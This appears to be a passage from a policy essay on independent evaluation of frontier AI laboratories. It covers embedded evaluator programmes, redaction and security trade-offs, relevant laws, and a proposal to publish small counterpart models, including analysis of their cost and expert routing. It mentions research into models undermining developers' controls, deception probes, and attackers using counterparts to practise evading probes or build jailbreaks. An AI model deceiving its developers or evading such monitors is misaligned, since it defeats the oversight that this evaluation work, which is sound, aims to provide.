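- Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
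- METR will sample versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which could show how behaviour changes during training.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals, the closest match to the checks on experts and causes. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

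Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI promised, and Transluce agrees that it doesn't have that level of access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

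Redactions could also keep the public from judging the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review that began before the embedded programme, lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that full publication could show competitors how to go faster. This argument is weaker for a deception probe. Publishing the probe's recall, false-alarm rate and number of test cases would hardly help anyone train a better model, and the laboratory could withhold the examples the probe missed to avoid helping attackers.

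The security objection is that each outside organisation is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work on the developer's premises under its security controls, with background checks and limits on what they take away. Attackers who broke into METR's own servers would then find less to steal. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outside evaluation takes staff time, which standard contracts and a dedicated contact person can reduce. The March trial needed only one evaluator for three weeks, but checking a probe after every stage of training would take much more work.

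### What current codes and laws require

A laboratory can withdraw voluntary access whenever it wants. Charnock and colleagues cite two rules that make outside scrutiny less optional. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

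These provisions settle who must do the work, but they don't by themselves give outsiders the right to record activations or inspect routing. Most outside evaluators have so far tested models by sending them prompts, which can confirm that a model deceives but not that a probe covers the model's experts. A yearly audit is also too infrequent for a model that changes several times a year. It would be more useful if a laboratory wrote the four checks into its published framework, because an auditor could then ask for the records of each test.

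An evaluator can test a laboratory's model without taking away its weights or activations. Developers might reasonably object to a law that made them hand over either, because that would create a serious risk of theft. The evaluator could instead supply secret test cases and have the laboratory return only the probe's scores and the number of tokens each expert processed. This works best with an evaluator on site, because someone has to confirm that the laboratory ran the test on the right model. The test would take little computation, since the model only has to process a few hundred answers, but the evaluator would need to write new cases each time.

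### Small public counterparts

Upadhyay and colleagues propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to publish the weights of a small counterpart, with 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, so that research wouldn't depend on access to the laboratory. The small model would have an identical or closely matching type of architecture, train on the same data with the same objectives, and then learn from the large model's outputs. The company would have to release it within one to three months of the frontier model, under a permissive licence and with enough documentation for others to reproduce the process. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year, and regulators could later fine companies that didn't comply or suspend their releases.

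They estimate the cost for a counterpart with 8 billion parameters at $92,759.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Learning from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |

The cost estimate is probably too low for the model the proposal describes. Upadhyay and colleagues put it at about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model, which implies a frontier cost of about $93 million. But as they note, cost should rise in proportion to size when the training data are the same. A counterpart 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's size would then cost about $0.5 million to $4.6 million. They expect savings from sharing the large model's data and training software, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Even the higher figure is only a twentieth of the frontier model's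 cost, so money isn't the main objection to the proposal.

### Whether a counterpart would keep the routing

The steering experiments behind the proposal used dense models. A smaller counterpart of a sparse system would also need routing similar to the full system's, which is difficult to achieve when shrinking a model.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case because its dimensions are public. A version at 5% of its size with full-sized experts would have room for only about 13 per layer instead of 256. If it still selected eight, more than half the experts would run for every token. It couldn't keep the original routing ratio of 1 in 32, because it would have to select less than half an expert per token. The alternative is to keep all 256 experts and shrink them. The next table shows the approximate result if the model keeps its depth and the other dimensions shrink in proportion.

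| | DeepSeek-V3 | 5% counterpart | 0.5% counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671B | 34B | 3.4B |
| Experts selected / available | 8 / 256 | 8 / 256 | 8 / 256 |
| Length of the residual-stream vector | 7,168 | 1,600 | 510 |
| Neurons per expert | 2,048 | 460 | 145 |
| Largest share of the vector's dimensions that the router can read | 3.6% | 16% | 50% |

The smaller counterparts keep the large model's routing ratio, but their routers respond to a larger share of the residual stream. A router with 256 experts can respond to at most 256 directions, which is a small fraction of the dimensions in DeepSeek-V3's stream but about half of those in the smallest counterpart's. A random steering vector would therefore disturb the routing far more in that counterpart. As a result, researchers might reject a steering method that works well on the large model, or develop elaborate protection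 against a problem the large model barely has.

Developers don't necessarily preserve the routing ratio in a smaller model, even with a looser size limit. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model is 18% of the size of the larger one. Both select four experts per token, but the smaller model has 32 to choose from instead of 128, so its routing ratio is four times as high. The proposal's requirement of a "closely matching" architecture could allow the same change.

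A stricter rule would conflict with another part of the proposal, where Upadhyay and colleagues tell companies that the size range will let them keep the frontier model's exact scale and architecture secret. If the counterpart had to copy the frontier model's number of experts and routing ratio, publishing the counterpart would reveal both. Anthropic is unwilling to publish such details even through METR, so companies would probably resist this requirement more than any other.

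Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale and recommend continuing to test whether findings transfer. Before releasing anything, a laboratory could train the counterpart, run the deception probe's full set of checks on both models and let an on-site evaluator publish the differences in recall and false alarms. If the probe caught 97% of deceptive answers in the counterpart and 80% in the large model, outsiders would know not to rely on the counterpart to estimate the large model's error rates. They could still use it to find faults in their tools, such as software that skips the experts.

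The better the counterpart works, the stronger the security objection becomes. If defenders can develop a steering vector or probe on the small model and use it on the large one, attackers can use the small model to develop jailbreaks or practise avoiding the probe. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a security evaluation before release, a delay of up to three months and output filters. The evaluation could prevent the release of an obviously dangerous model, but the delay only postpones attacks, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. The small model's limited ability offers some protection against direct misuse, but much less against attackers who only want to practise on it.
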